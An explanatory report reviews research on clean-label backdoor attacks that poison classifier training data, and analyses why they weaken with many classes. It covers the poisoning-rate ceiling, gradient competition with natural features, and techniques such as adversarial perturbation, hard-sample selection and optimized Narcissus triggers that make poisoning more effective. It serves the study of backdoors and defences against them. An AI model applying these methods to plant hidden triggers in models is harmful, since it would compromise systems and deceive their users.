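# Clean-label backdoor attacks and why they weaken when there are many classes

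## What a clean-label backdoor attack is

A clean-label backdoor attack tampers with a classifier through its training data. The attacker makes small changes to some of the training examples but leaves every label correct. A model trained on the altered data works normally on ordinary inputs, but it assigns inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chose in advance. Researchers have often found that these attacks weaken as the number of classes grows, so a method that works against a classifier with ten classes may have almost no effect on one with a hundred. Several mechanisms could cause this weakening, and telling them apart requires knowing how training works, what the attacker can change and how researchers measure success.

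### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input x, say a photograph, and returns one of K classes. Nobody writes the rule by hand. People collect N examples, attach to each a label y that names its class, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, θ) until its answers agree with the labels as far as possible. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write this in its standard form:

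θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ L(x_i, y_i, θ)

Here L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability and near zero when it gives that label a high one. Training repeatedly computes the loss on a small random batch of examples and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Turner and colleagues used 100,000 such steps.

A model can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, even one a person would consider irrelevant to the label. If a mark in the corner of a picture predicts the label "bird" as well as a beak does, the model can use the mark instead. Examples the model gets wrong change its parameters much more at each training step than examples it already gets right, so hard examples have an outsized influence on the finished model.

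### Dirty labels, and why people can catch them

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor as a risk of outsourced training. A customer who pays someone else to train a network may get back one that scores very well on the customer's own test data but misbehaves on inputs the supplier chose. The paper's first example was a classifier of handwritten digits. Later researchers carried out the attack by changing only the training data, which is the setting this report covers.

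In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker picks a few training images at random, stamps a small pattern in the corner of each, and changes their labels to the target class. If the target class is "bird", the dataset now contains some marked trucks and frogs labeled "bird". This is called a dirty-label attack (some papers say "poison-label"). It works because the pictures don't show what their label says and the mark is the one thing they share, so the easiest way for the model to lower its loss on them is to treat the mark as a sign of birds. After training, the model classifies almost any picture with the mark as a bird. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, altering 75 of the 50,000 images was enough to make it highly effective.

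An attacker who mislabels images risks being caught, because a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who sees it. No reviewer will look through 50,000 images, but a crude filter can narrow the search. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set that contained 100 poisoned ones. They then looked at the 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least probable. These included more than 20 of the poisoned images, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The filter missed most of the poisoned images, but a reviewer who finds twenty mislabelled images with the same mark in the corner can then search the rest of the dataset for that mark.

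### The clean-label case

A clean-label backdoor attack alters training examples but keeps their labels correct, so wrong labels can't reveal it. Let D be the training set, t the target class, D_t the examples whose correct label is t, and N_t their number. The attacker chooses a subset S of D_t with m members and replaces each pair (x, t) in S with (G(x), t), where G is the alteration the attack uses. All other examples stay the same. At test time, the attacker applies the trigger T to an input x from another class, called the source class, and succeeds if f(T(x)) = t, where f is the model.

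G and T can be different operations. In the simplest attacks, both stamp the same pattern, but Turner and colleagues first distorted each training image slightly to make it harder to classify, then added the trigger. In test-time amplification, the attacker stamps a faint pattern on the training images, which people may inspect, and a bolder one on the test input, which perhaps nobody will inspect. This can change results a great deal.

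Dirty-label training data contain examples of what the attacker wants later, such as a truck with a mark and the label "bird". In a clean-label attack, the mark appears only on birds, so the model has to carry the association over to trucks and frogs without any training example of a marked truck or frog. Turner and colleagues found that a trigger that needed 75 dirty-label images on CIFAR-10 was ineffective with fewer than 300 images in the plain clean-label version. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but rest on more realistic assumptions. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in models that handle both images and text, still describes clean-label attacks as generally weaker and stealthier than dirty-label ones.

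Writers define "clean" in slightly different ways. Turner and colleagues require every poisoned example to look correctly labelled to a human. Under NIST's definition, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other outside process labels it. Such an attacker has no choice but to use clean labels. The distinction hardly matters in most image experiments, because researchers start with correctly labelled pictures and keep the changes small.

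### The attacker's powers and aims

In the usual threat model (what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do), someone trains a model on data gathered from many outside sources, and the attacker supplies or alters a limited part of that data. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the attacker cannot change the model's architecture, the training procedure or the optimisation. The attacker must still be able to put the trigger in some inputs at test time, since the backdoor is useless otherwise.

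Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary much more. Turner and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most people use standard ones. They also tested an attacker with less knowledge, who had data from a different dataset and prepared the poison with a different type of network. The attack was less effective but still worked. Many clean-label attacks depend on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to stand in for the unknown victim model. Yang and colleagues don't need one. They choose the trigger before seeing any training images, and use target-class images only to stamp the trigger onto them.

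Most image attacks also have a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. With a budget of 10/255, no colour value can change by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit keeps the altered pictures looking ordinary.

Within these limits, the attacker wants the model to classify inputs with the trigger as the target class, and to be as accurate on other inputs as it would have been without the attack. Accuracy matters because a model that failed routine tests would probably never reach users.

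### How researchers measure success

Attack success rate measures the first goal. It is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger:

attack success rate = P[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

The condition y ≠ t keeps images of the target class from counting as successes. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula without it, taken over all test inputs. By that formula, a perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger would score 10% on ten equally sized classes and 1% on a hundred, so a comparison across datasets would show a decline even with no backdoor. With the condition, a model without a backdoor can still score above zero. Yang and colleagues applied their trigger to models trained on clean data and measured 5.20% on CIFAR-10 and 0.07% on CIFAR-100, its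 hundred-class counterpart.

Clean accuracy measures the second goal. It is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and is best compared with that of a model trained on unaltered data. Turner and colleagues saw no apparent effect on clean accuracy until they poisoned every image of the target class. The model then relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class whenever the trigger was absent. Such a failure would lower accuracy by about ten points with ten equal classes, an obvious drop, but by only about one point with a hundred.

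Papers use "poisoning rate" for two different fractions. The global poisoning rate, m/N, is the number of altered examples divided by the total number of training examples. The in-class poisoning rate, m/N_t, is the number of altered examples divided by the number of training examples in the target class. Yang and colleagues altered 50 images in CIFAR-100, which is 0.1% of the 50,000 training images and 10% of the 500 in the target class. When all K classes are the same size, the in-class rate is K times the global rate.

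There is no standard way to define the poisoning rate. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) defines it as a fraction of the whole training set. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), which concerns datasets enlarged with synthetic images, defines it as a fraction of the target class. Turner and colleagues report the target-class rate for their clean-label attacks and the whole-set rate for the dirty-label attack they reproduced. So "10% poisoning" on CIFAR-100 could mean 50 images or 5,000, and 5,000 is ten times the number of images in the target class.

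### Images, point clouds and the datasets

Six datasets supply much of the evidence.

| Dataset | What it contains | Classes (K) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 100 |
| IN-100 | larger photographs, a subset of ImageNet | 100 |
| ShapeNetPart | 3D shapes | 16 |
| PartNet | 3D shapes | 24 |
| ModelNet40 | 3D shapes | 40 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in both the number of classes and the number of training images per class, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. Both have 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, but Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 5,000 per class for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues' version of IN-100 consists of the first hundred classes of ImageNet in alphabetical order. It has 129,395 training images of 224 by 224 pixels, of which 1,300 belong to the target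 class. Their attack on it altered 520 of those 1,300 images, which is 0.4% of the dataset and 40% of the class.

The 3D datasets hold point clouds, which describe a shape as a set of points with coordinates (x, y, z). The points have no order, so a classifier has to give the same answer whatever order they are listed in. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) met this requirement in *PointNet* by passing every point through the same small network, then keeping only the largest value of each feature across all points. They showed that the result depends on a limited set of key points. A small cluster of added points can therefore sway the classifier if some of them become key points.

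Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PointNCBW*, sampled 1,024 points from each shape and used 50 points drawn from a tiny sphere as their trigger, about 5% of the total. They tested it on all three 3D datasets in the table. ModelNet40 is small compared with image collections. It has 12,311 computer models of man-made objects, 9,843 of them for training, or about 246 per class on average. PartNet is larger, with 26,671 models. Mo, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *PartNet*, built it to study object parts, but Wei and colleagues use it to classify whole shapes.

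Dataset owners use the same technique as a watermark. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022), Li, Zhu and colleagues plant a backdoor in a dataset before its release and later check whether a suspect model responds to the trigger, which would suggest that someone trained it on their data. This practice is called dataset ownership verification. Some of the evidence therefore comes from copyright research, such as Li, Bai and colleagues' *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) for images and the work of Wei and colleagues for point clouds. These papers usually report a watermark success rate, the share of verification samples on which the planted behaviour appears.

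### Three candidate explanations

There are three possible explanations for why clean-label attacks weaken when there are more classes, and all three can be partly true. The first is that the attacker can poison only one class, which with K equal classes is at most 1/K of the data. The second is that the example's own content outweighs the trigger. The model can recognize a bird in a picture labeled "bird" without using the trigger, so it learns less about the trigger from that example. The third is that a dataset with many classes tends to have many source classes and few examples per class, so the model has fewer target-class examples from which to learn the trigger, and the trigger must override more kinds of content at test time.

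## First explanation: only one class can be poisoned

Wei and colleagues state this explanation most clearly. They found that PointCBA, the only clean-label watermark then available for point clouds, did badly on datasets with many classes. They said this was because PointCBA, like the usual clean-label attacks on images, can add the trigger only to examples of the target class.

### Why the trigger has to go on the target class

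These attacks use a positive trigger, which raises the predicted probability of the target class. If that class is "bird", the trigger has to appear in training examples labelled "bird". An attacker who can't change labels can therefore poison only examples of birds.

Marking some trucks as well would do harm, because their labels stay "truck". If the attacker marks m birds and q examples from other classes, the share of marked examples with the label "bird" is m/(m + q). With q = 0, the mark predicts "bird" perfectly. With as many marked trucks as marked birds, it predicts "bird" only half the time, and if the attacker marks the same fraction of every class, the mark carries no information about the label at all. (Wei and colleagues' own watermark avoids the restriction with a negative trigger, which lowers the probability of the target class and goes on examples from other classes.)

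### The 1/K ceiling

The bound takes two lines to derive. The poisoned examples are a subset of the target class, so m ≤ N_t, which is how Yang and colleagues state the limit. Dividing both sides by the size of the training set gives

m/N ≤ N_t/N

If all K classes are the same size, then N_t = N/K and the right-hand side is 1/K. The choice of trigger doesn't change this, because the bound depends only on which training examples can contain the trigger.

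| Classes (K) | Highest possible global rate | Share of the target class needed for a global rate of 1% | Share needed for a global rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 40% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | impossible | 100% |

With a thousand classes, a global poisoning rate of 1% would require ten times as many target-class examples as there are. A dirty-label attacker, by contrast, can poison examples from the other K − 1 classes, so the ceiling is at least 1 − 1/K and rises with the number of classes. On a balanced dataset with a hundred classes, a dirty-label attacker can easily poison 5% of the data, while a clean-label attacker can poison at most 1%.

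The ceiling is easy to miss in papers that report in-class rates, such as *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), because an in-class rate can reach 100% whatever K is.

Turner and colleagues found that poisoning the whole class ruins the model's clean accuracy on it, so in practice the attacker will want to poison only part of it. The attacker may also control only a fraction a of the class, which lowers the highest possible global poisoning rate in a balanced dataset to a/K.

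*Wicked Oddities* (2024), a paper on choosing which examples to poison, includes an experiment in which the attacker can supply only part of the data for a single CIFAR-10 class. The attack is SIG, whose trigger is a sinusoidal pattern, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Success fell as the accessible part shrank from 50% to 20% of the class, but it was still 68.92% at 20%. It may have fallen because the method picks images that are hard to classify, and the attacker had fewer to choose from. The limit on how many images could be poisoned probably wasn't the cause, because 20% of the class is 1,000 images and the attacker poisoned at most 250. The 5% must refer to the class or the accessible part of it, since 5% of the whole dataset would be 2,500 images.

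### PointCBA on three collections of shapes

Wei and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of PointCBA with four dirty-label methods on ShapeNetPart, PartNet and ModelNet40. They picked one target class at random in each dataset (Knife, Door and Keyboard respectively) and altered 1% of the data. They then trained PointNet and its successor PointNet++, which also learns from the neighbourhood around each point, on the altered datasets. The table gives watermark success rates in percent, with PointNet first and PointNet++ second.

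| Method | Labels | ShapeNetPart (K = 16) | PartNet (K = 24) | ModelNet40 (K = 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointCBA | clean | 64.8 / 68.6 | 34.3 / 54.0 | 31.3 / 50.9 |
| PCBA | dirty | 98.5 / 98.9 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 98.9 / 99.3 |
| PointPBA-Ball | dirty | 100 / 99.5 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 99.8 / 99.5 |
| PointPBA-Rotation | dirty | 84.0 / 89.6 | 86.0 / 93.1 | 68.8 / 81.9 |
| IRBA | dirty | 92.1 / 96.9 | 85.0 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 88.7 |

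PointCBA becomes less effective on both networks each time the number of classes increases. Only one of the 24 dirty-label results is below 80%. Bad training doesn't explain PointCBA's failures, since networks trained on its data classified ordinary shapes with accuracy within one percentage point of that of networks trained on unaltered data.

So far this is what the explanation predicts. The trouble is that PointCBA wasn't at its ceiling. If the classes were equal in size, the ceiling would be 6.25% on ShapeNetPart, about 4.2% on PartNet and 2.5% on ModelNet40, and Wei and colleagues used 1% throughout. On ModelNet40, that is about 98 training shapes, or 40% of a class of average size. (The real classes vary in size, so these figures are rough.)

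The dirty-label methods also altered 1% of the data. On ModelNet40 with PointNet, PCBA reached 98.9% and PointCBA 31.3%. A limit on the amount of poison can't explain this gap, because both methods used the same amount. They differ in more than their labels, so the comparison doesn't show exactly why PointCBA did worse, but the network seems to have learned much less from each altered example when its label was correct.

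The size of the decline also doesn't match the fall in the ceiling. On PointNet, PointCBA's success rate fell by 30.5 points from 16 to 24 classes, but by only 3.0 points from 24 to 40. On PointNet++, it fell by 14.6 and 3.1 points. The ceiling falls by a third in the first step and by two-fifths in the second, so a simple link between ceiling and success would predict a substantial loss both times. Changing the network mattered far more than going from 24 to 40 classes, with PointNet++ scoring almost 20 points higher than PointNet on both PartNet and ModelNet40.

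Three datasets with one target class each are too few to support a precise claim about K, because knives, doors and keyboards may differ in how easily a network associates them with a trigger. Wei and colleagues varied the target class for their own watermark, but the comparison with PointCBA uses only one target class per dataset.

Two of the dirty-label methods also weakened between ShapeNetPart and ModelNet40, although neither is limited to poisoning samples from one class. On PointNet, PointPBA-Rotation lost 15.2 points and IRBA lost 11.3. Something other than the one-class limit must therefore make some triggers less effective on ModelNet40. PointCBA lost more, 33.5 points, but part of that loss may have nothing to do with clean labels.

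### Adding classes to ModelNet40

A second experiment avoids some of these problems by staying within one dataset. Wei and colleagues built subsets of ModelNet40 by sampling shapes from different numbers of its classes. They watermarked each subset and trained a PointNet on it with the same settings as before. PointCBA's success rate dropped substantially as the number of classes grew, falling below 40% with more than 30 classes. The success rate of Wei and colleagues' own negative-trigger watermark stayed above 80%.

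This is better evidence that clean-label attacks are weaker when there are more classes, because all the shapes come from the same collection, but the number of classes itself may not be the cause. The ceiling again doesn't easily explain the result, because with 30 equal classes an attacker could poison up to 3.3% of the data, more than three times the rate Wei and colleagues used.

The ceiling does limit how much poison an attacker can add to strengthen a weak attack. Wei and colleagues found that raising the poisoning rate improved their watermark. An attacker whose attack fails at 1% can raise the rate to 10% if there are ten equal classes, to 2.5% if there are forty, and not at all if there are a hundred. The most defensible version of the explanation seems to me to be that an attack can weaken for other reasons as classes multiply, and the 1/K bound then stops the attacker from making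 up the loss with more poisoned examples.

That restriction only matters to an attacker who needs to poison many samples, and some attacks need very few. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 after altering 20 images with a perturbation budget of 10/255. Those images are 0.04% of the training set, which would fit within a single class of a balanced dataset with as many as 2,500 classes. Their attack on the hundred classes of IN-100 needed far more, 0.4% of the data and a budget of 16/255, but it still succeeded more than 83% of the time. PointCBA did much worse on forty classes with more than twice that poisoning rate. Images and point clouds are too different to compare the exact numbers closely, but these results show that a low limit on the poisoning rate doesn't make every clean-label attack fail.

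### When classes differ in size

Real datasets are rarely balanced, and in an unbalanced one the largest fraction an attacker can poison is the target class's share of the data, N_t/N, whatever the number of classes. If the target class makes up 20% of a hundred-class dataset, the attacker can poison up to 20% of the data, compared with 10% in a balanced ten-class dataset. An attacker who can choose the target can pick a large class, but one who wants to target a rare class may have very few examples to poison.

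Researchers often create unbalanced data by removing images so that class sizes fall exponentially from the largest class to the smallest, which they call a long-tailed dataset. Cutting CIFAR-10 this way, with 5,000 images in the largest class and 100 in the smallest, leaves about 14,000 images. The attacker can then poison at most about 36% of the dataset by targeting the largest class, but only 0.7% by targeting the smallest, although K = 10 in both cases.

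*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) reports a clean-label attack that was weaker than a dirty-label one even though it stayed far below the ceiling. In CovType, a dataset of table rows, the target class has 6,075 training examples. That is about 1.6% of the data, roughly the ceiling of a balanced dataset with sixty classes. On a network called TabNet, the clean-label attack needed about three times the poisoning rate of the dirty-label one to match its success. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the rule that only target-class examples can carry the trigger. But the attack needed just 121 examples, about 2% of the class, so it had plenty left to poison, and the rate was higher because each clean-label example had less effect.

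With unbalanced data, researchers can also vary the size of the target class while keeping K fixed. In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this with long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which the largest class was 50 and 10 times the size of the smallest, respectively. They ran two clean-label attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, and grouped the results by whether the target class was in the largest, middle or smallest third of classes by size.

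| Attack and dataset | Large target class | Medium target class | Small target class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-consistent, long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 94.8% | 33.7% |
| SIG, long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 84.6% | 41.4% |
| Label-consistent, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 41.0% | 46.6% | 4.6% |
| SIG, long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.1% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that small classes contain too few images for an effective clean-label attack. Three of the four rows fit this conclusion. The dirty-label attacks they tested were not weaker on small classes, and one of them, WaNet, did slightly better on small target classes in long-tailed CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues suggest that relabelled images make up a large share of a small class, which makes the trigger easier to learn.

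The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. According to the 2026 supplement to *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, both clean-label attacks poisoned 50% of the target class on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 80% on long-tailed CIFAR-100. The smallest class in long-tailed CIFAR-100 can have no more than 50 images, so at most 40 could be poisoned. SIG still succeeded about 90% of the time against small classes. Pang and colleagues had doubled the strength of its trigger for this dataset, which may have made up for the shortage of images.

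The supplement also repeats the comparison on other models and data. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, SIG's success rate on long-tailed CIFAR-10 fell from 56.1% for large target classes to 3.6% for small ones. On a long-tailed set of ten ImageNet classes, it fell from 84.7% to 6.2%. The number of classes, K, is fixed within each dataset, so it can't explain these declines. They show that the size of the target class matters, as the general form of the bound would suggest.

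Class size also matters because a model trained on unbalanced data tends to favour the classes it has seen most, so a trigger that points to a rare class has to overcome that bias as well as a limited supply of poison. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found that this bias helped the attacker when the target was the largest class. They added a trigger to handwritten digits from small classes and relabelled them as the largest class. With the number of poisoned images held fixed, the attack succeeded more often as the imbalance grew. This was a dirty-label attack, so it doesn't test the clean-label ceiling, but it shows that imbalance can change an attack's success without changing the amount of poison.

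Pang and colleagues' supplementary results suggest that the same bias explains part of the clean-label failure. They repeated the long-tailed CIFAR-10 experiments with logit adjustment, a training method that corrects the model's scores for how common each class is. SIG's success rate against small target classes rose from 41.4% to 72.8% at the same in-class poisoning rate, while the label-consistent attack's fell slightly, from 33.7% to 31.2%.

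## Second explanation: the example's own content outweighs the trigger

On ModelNet40, PointCBA and the dirty-label attacks altered the same number of shapes, but most of the dirty-label attacks did far better. The gap would make sense if the trigger has to compete with the example's natural features, which already support the correct label.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. In *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*, they argue that clean-label attacks on neural networks that classify graphs are weak because the ordinary structure of target-class graphs overshadows the trigger during training.

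### The same trigger with right and wrong labels

Turner and colleagues first tried the simplest clean-label attack, stamping the small black-and-white corner pattern from *BadNets* on CIFAR-10 images of the target class and changing nothing else. They tested each of the ten classes as the target. Even with 1,250 marked images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class.

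*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks with right and wrong labels, adding the trigger to 25 CIFAR-10 images each time. The corner pattern succeeded 88.12% of the time with wrong labels and 2.60% with right ones. For Blend, a trigger that mixes a second pattern into the whole image, the figures were 77.99% and 1.40%. The one-class limit can't explain these gaps, because 25 images are only 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 class.

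Adding much more poison does eventually help. Zeng and colleagues found that simple clean-label attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time once 70% of the target class carried the trigger. But by then, accuracy on target-class images without the trigger had fallen from 94% to about 85%, while accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%.

A corner pattern can also fail for reasons other than competition. *Wicked Oddities* reports 78.28% success with the pattern on 20% of a CIFAR-10 class, whereas Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *COMBAT*, measured 5.49% with the pattern on half the class. Differences in training could produce a gap like this. Many people randomly crop and flip images during training, which can hide or move a corner mark. Turner and colleagues found that this made a single-corner trigger essentially useless. They left these transformations out of their basic experiments,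 so their baseline probably failed for another reason.

### Why easy examples teach the model so little

Turner and colleagues trace the failure to the way training weights its examples. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The model computes a score z_j for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

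p = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating the loss with respect to the correct class's score gives

∂L/∂z_t = −(1 − p)

Each training step pushes the correct class's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that class. When p is near 1, the push is close to zero.

In a simplified model, the "bird" score of an image is n + w·s, where n is the evidence from natural features, s is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is the weight the model learns for the trigger. Each training step on a marked image labelled "bird" raises w in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to "bird". If p is 0.01 for a marked truck labelled "bird" and 0.99 for a marked bird the model already recognises, then 1 − p is 0.99 for the truck and 0.01 for the bird, so the truck raises w 99 times as much.

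Early in training p is low for every image, so w does grow somewhat. But natural features occur throughout the class, while the trigger occurs in only m of its N_t images. If 75 of 5,000 bird images carry the trigger, the features that all birds share are reinforced about 67 times as often as the trigger. These features soon bring p close to 1, and w stops growing while it is still small. Real networks don't combine evidence this simply, but the sketch explains why the same 75 images can plant a backdoor when labeled wrongly and do almost nothing when labeled correctly.

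A small w is also useless at test time. The model classifies a marked truck as "bird" only if w is larger than the truck's lead, the amount by which its truck score exceeds its bird score without the trigger. Training on mislabelled trucks forces w past that lead, because the loss on them stays high until w exceeds it, but training on marked birds doesn't, because their natural features also point to "bird". Turner and colleagues argue in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* that the trigger has to overpower the whole signal from an image's natural features. A clean-label attack must therefore get the model both to learn the trigger and to learn it strongly enough to override a different object.

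### Making the images harder to classify

If natural features are the obstacle, weakening them in the poisoned images should restore the attack. Turner and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The more effective one used adversarial perturbations, small changes calculated to make a classifier go wrong. Attackers normally apply them to test inputs, but Turner and colleagues applied them to training images before adding the trigger. For each image x of the target class t, they looked for the nearby image on which a separately trained model had the highest loss:

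x_adv = argmax L(x′, t) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Most experiments limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images to ε = 300, with colour values running from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 5 per value. With 75 such images, the attack's success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. Larger changes worked better. When the target was "airplane", raising ε to 600 or 1,200 brought the success rate above 70% with 75 images, while the plain version stayed near zero. But the labels became less plausible as the changes grew, and the largest changes visibly distorted the images.

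The other method used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn lists of numbers into realistic images. Turner and colleagues found the numbers that best reproduced a target-class image and an image from another class, then generated a picture from numbers part of the way between the two sets. A frog moved 20% of the way towards a horse still looks like a frog. With "deer" as the target, smaller shifts did no better than the plain attack, while shifts of 20% or more did substantially better when 300 images were poisoned.

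*HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on defending against backdoors, reran the GAN version with a quarter of the target class poisoned. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Both datasets have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain the difference. Competition between the trigger and the image's own content might explain it, since Fashion-MNIST is generally easier to classify, but two datasets are too few to tell.

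The adversarial version worked better than the GAN version, even though both make images harder to classify. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because interpolation tends to blur a picture, so the model can fit it with a weak link between trigger and label, and a weak link won't override a sharp picture of a truck. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them. They tested this by adding random noise to poisoned pictures of dogs. A little noise made the attack stronger and a lot made it weaker, which fits the explanation because heavy noise wipes out the content that the trigger would otherwise have to overcome.

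Turner and colleagues also found more direct evidence of competition by poisoning 300 pictures of cars and measuring the model's loss on each one during training, with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was similar to that on ordinary images and often lower, but without the trigger it stayed high throughout training. The model was fitting these pictures mainly through the trigger and had not learned to recognise the cars in them.

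Random cropping and flipping increased the attack's success when Turner and colleagues put the trigger pattern in all four corners of the image, so that part of it always survived. They conjecture that these transformations made the natural features harder to learn and so made the model rely more on the trigger.

### Strengthening the trigger with a fixed pattern

An attacker can also leave the natural features alone and make the trigger more prominent. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) treats the two approaches as separate goals, which it calls clean feature suppression and poisoning feature augmentation. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, for both, and reports that attack success more than doubled in some settings where the attacker had limited data.

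SIG is the standard example of a stronger fixed trigger. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduced it at about the same time as the label-consistent attack and demonstrated it on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The attacker overlays target-class images with faint stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave, and does nothing to obscure the images' content. The attack needs no surrogate model and no data from other classes, and the attacker doesn't have to choose source classes in advance.

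Later papers use SIG as a baseline because it is so simple. Huynh and colleagues measured 69.35% success on CIFAR-10 with half of the target class poisoned, compared with 5.49% for the corner pattern. With 25 poisoned images, SIG's success rate fell to 0.27%. A pattern spread over the whole image evidently gives the model more to learn from, but the model still relies on the natural features when only a few training images contain the pattern.

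### Choosing images that are already hard

Some images are hard to classify even before an attacker alters them. A bird photographed from an odd angle against a cluttered background may keep a high loss for much of training, so a trigger stamped on it should produce larger gradient updates than one stamped on a typical bird.

Gao, Li and colleagues used this principle in a clean-label attack in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (2023). According to *Wicked Oddities*, they train a surrogate model on the whole dataset and rank target-class images by one of three measures of difficulty: the loss on the image, the size of the gradient it produces, or the number of "forgetting events", times when the model gets the image right and later gets it wrong. The attacker then poisons the hardest images. Training the surrogate requires data from every class, which someone who supplies photographs of one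 bird species may not have.

*Wicked Oddities* first tests the principle on CIFAR-10. It ranks the images of a class by difficulty, measured as the distance between a surrogate model's predicted probabilities and the correct label. It then adds the SIG trigger to 10% of the class, taking the images from progressively harder parts of the ranking. The attack succeeded more often as the images got harder.

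The paper then removes the need for other classes. Its main method uses a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset to extract features from the target-class images. Each image's score is its average distance in these features from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are the most unusual. The scores agree only moderately with the surrogate's ranking (a correlation of 0.504), but using them still changed the results considerably. The table gives attack success rates in percent for a ResNet-18 network with 10% of the target class poisoned, using features from a network trained without labels.

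| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, hard images | GTSRB, random images | GTSRB, hard images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corner pattern (BadNets) | 45.01 | 91.68 | 5.80 | 10.91 |
| Blended pattern | 37.55 | 52.90 | 41.54 | 47.97 |
| SIG | 60.54 | 80.59 | 48.07 | 57.12 |

This is some of the clearest evidence for competition on CIFAR-10. Each pair of columns has the same trigger, number of poisoned images and target class, and differs only in the choice of images. Changing that choice doubled the corner pattern's success rate.

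GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes of unequal size. Choosing hard images helped there too, but only by 5 to 9 points, compared with 15 to 47 on CIFAR-10. When the attacker chose images at random and raised the poisoned share of the class from 5% to 20%, SIG's success rate rose by 28 points on CIFAR-10 but only one point on GTSRB.

One possible reason is that signs of the same type look nearly identical, so the class contains few hard examples. Another is that the borrowed network, trained on everyday photographs, may have picked the wrong signs. A result from a second selection method in *Wicked Oddities* points to this problem. The method trains a surrogate to tell the target class apart from unrelated photographs, and in one version the photographs keep their original class labels. With a different victim network, VGG19, that version did worse than random selection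 on GTSRB for both SIG and the blended pattern. The larger number of classes could also have contributed, but GTSRB differs from CIFAR-10 in too many ways to tell.

### A trigger that resembles the target class

Zeng and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to the choice of trigger. A corner pattern or a set of stripes has nothing to do with birds, so the model has to learn the association from scratch, in competition with features that do indicate birds. Their attack, Narcissus, uses a trigger that neural networks already associate with the target class, even though a person would not.

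They find it by solving

δ* = argmin Σ L(f_sur(x + δ), t) over all δ within the perturbation budget

where the sum runs over the target-class images and f_sur is a surrogate model. This reverses the calculation Turner and colleagues used. They changed each image to raise the loss on its correct label and so weaken its natural features. Zeng and colleagues look for one change that lowers the loss on every image of the class, and it acts as a concentrated version of the features those images share. In the simplified model above, w is already well above zero before the attacker poisons anything, and training only has to strengthen it.

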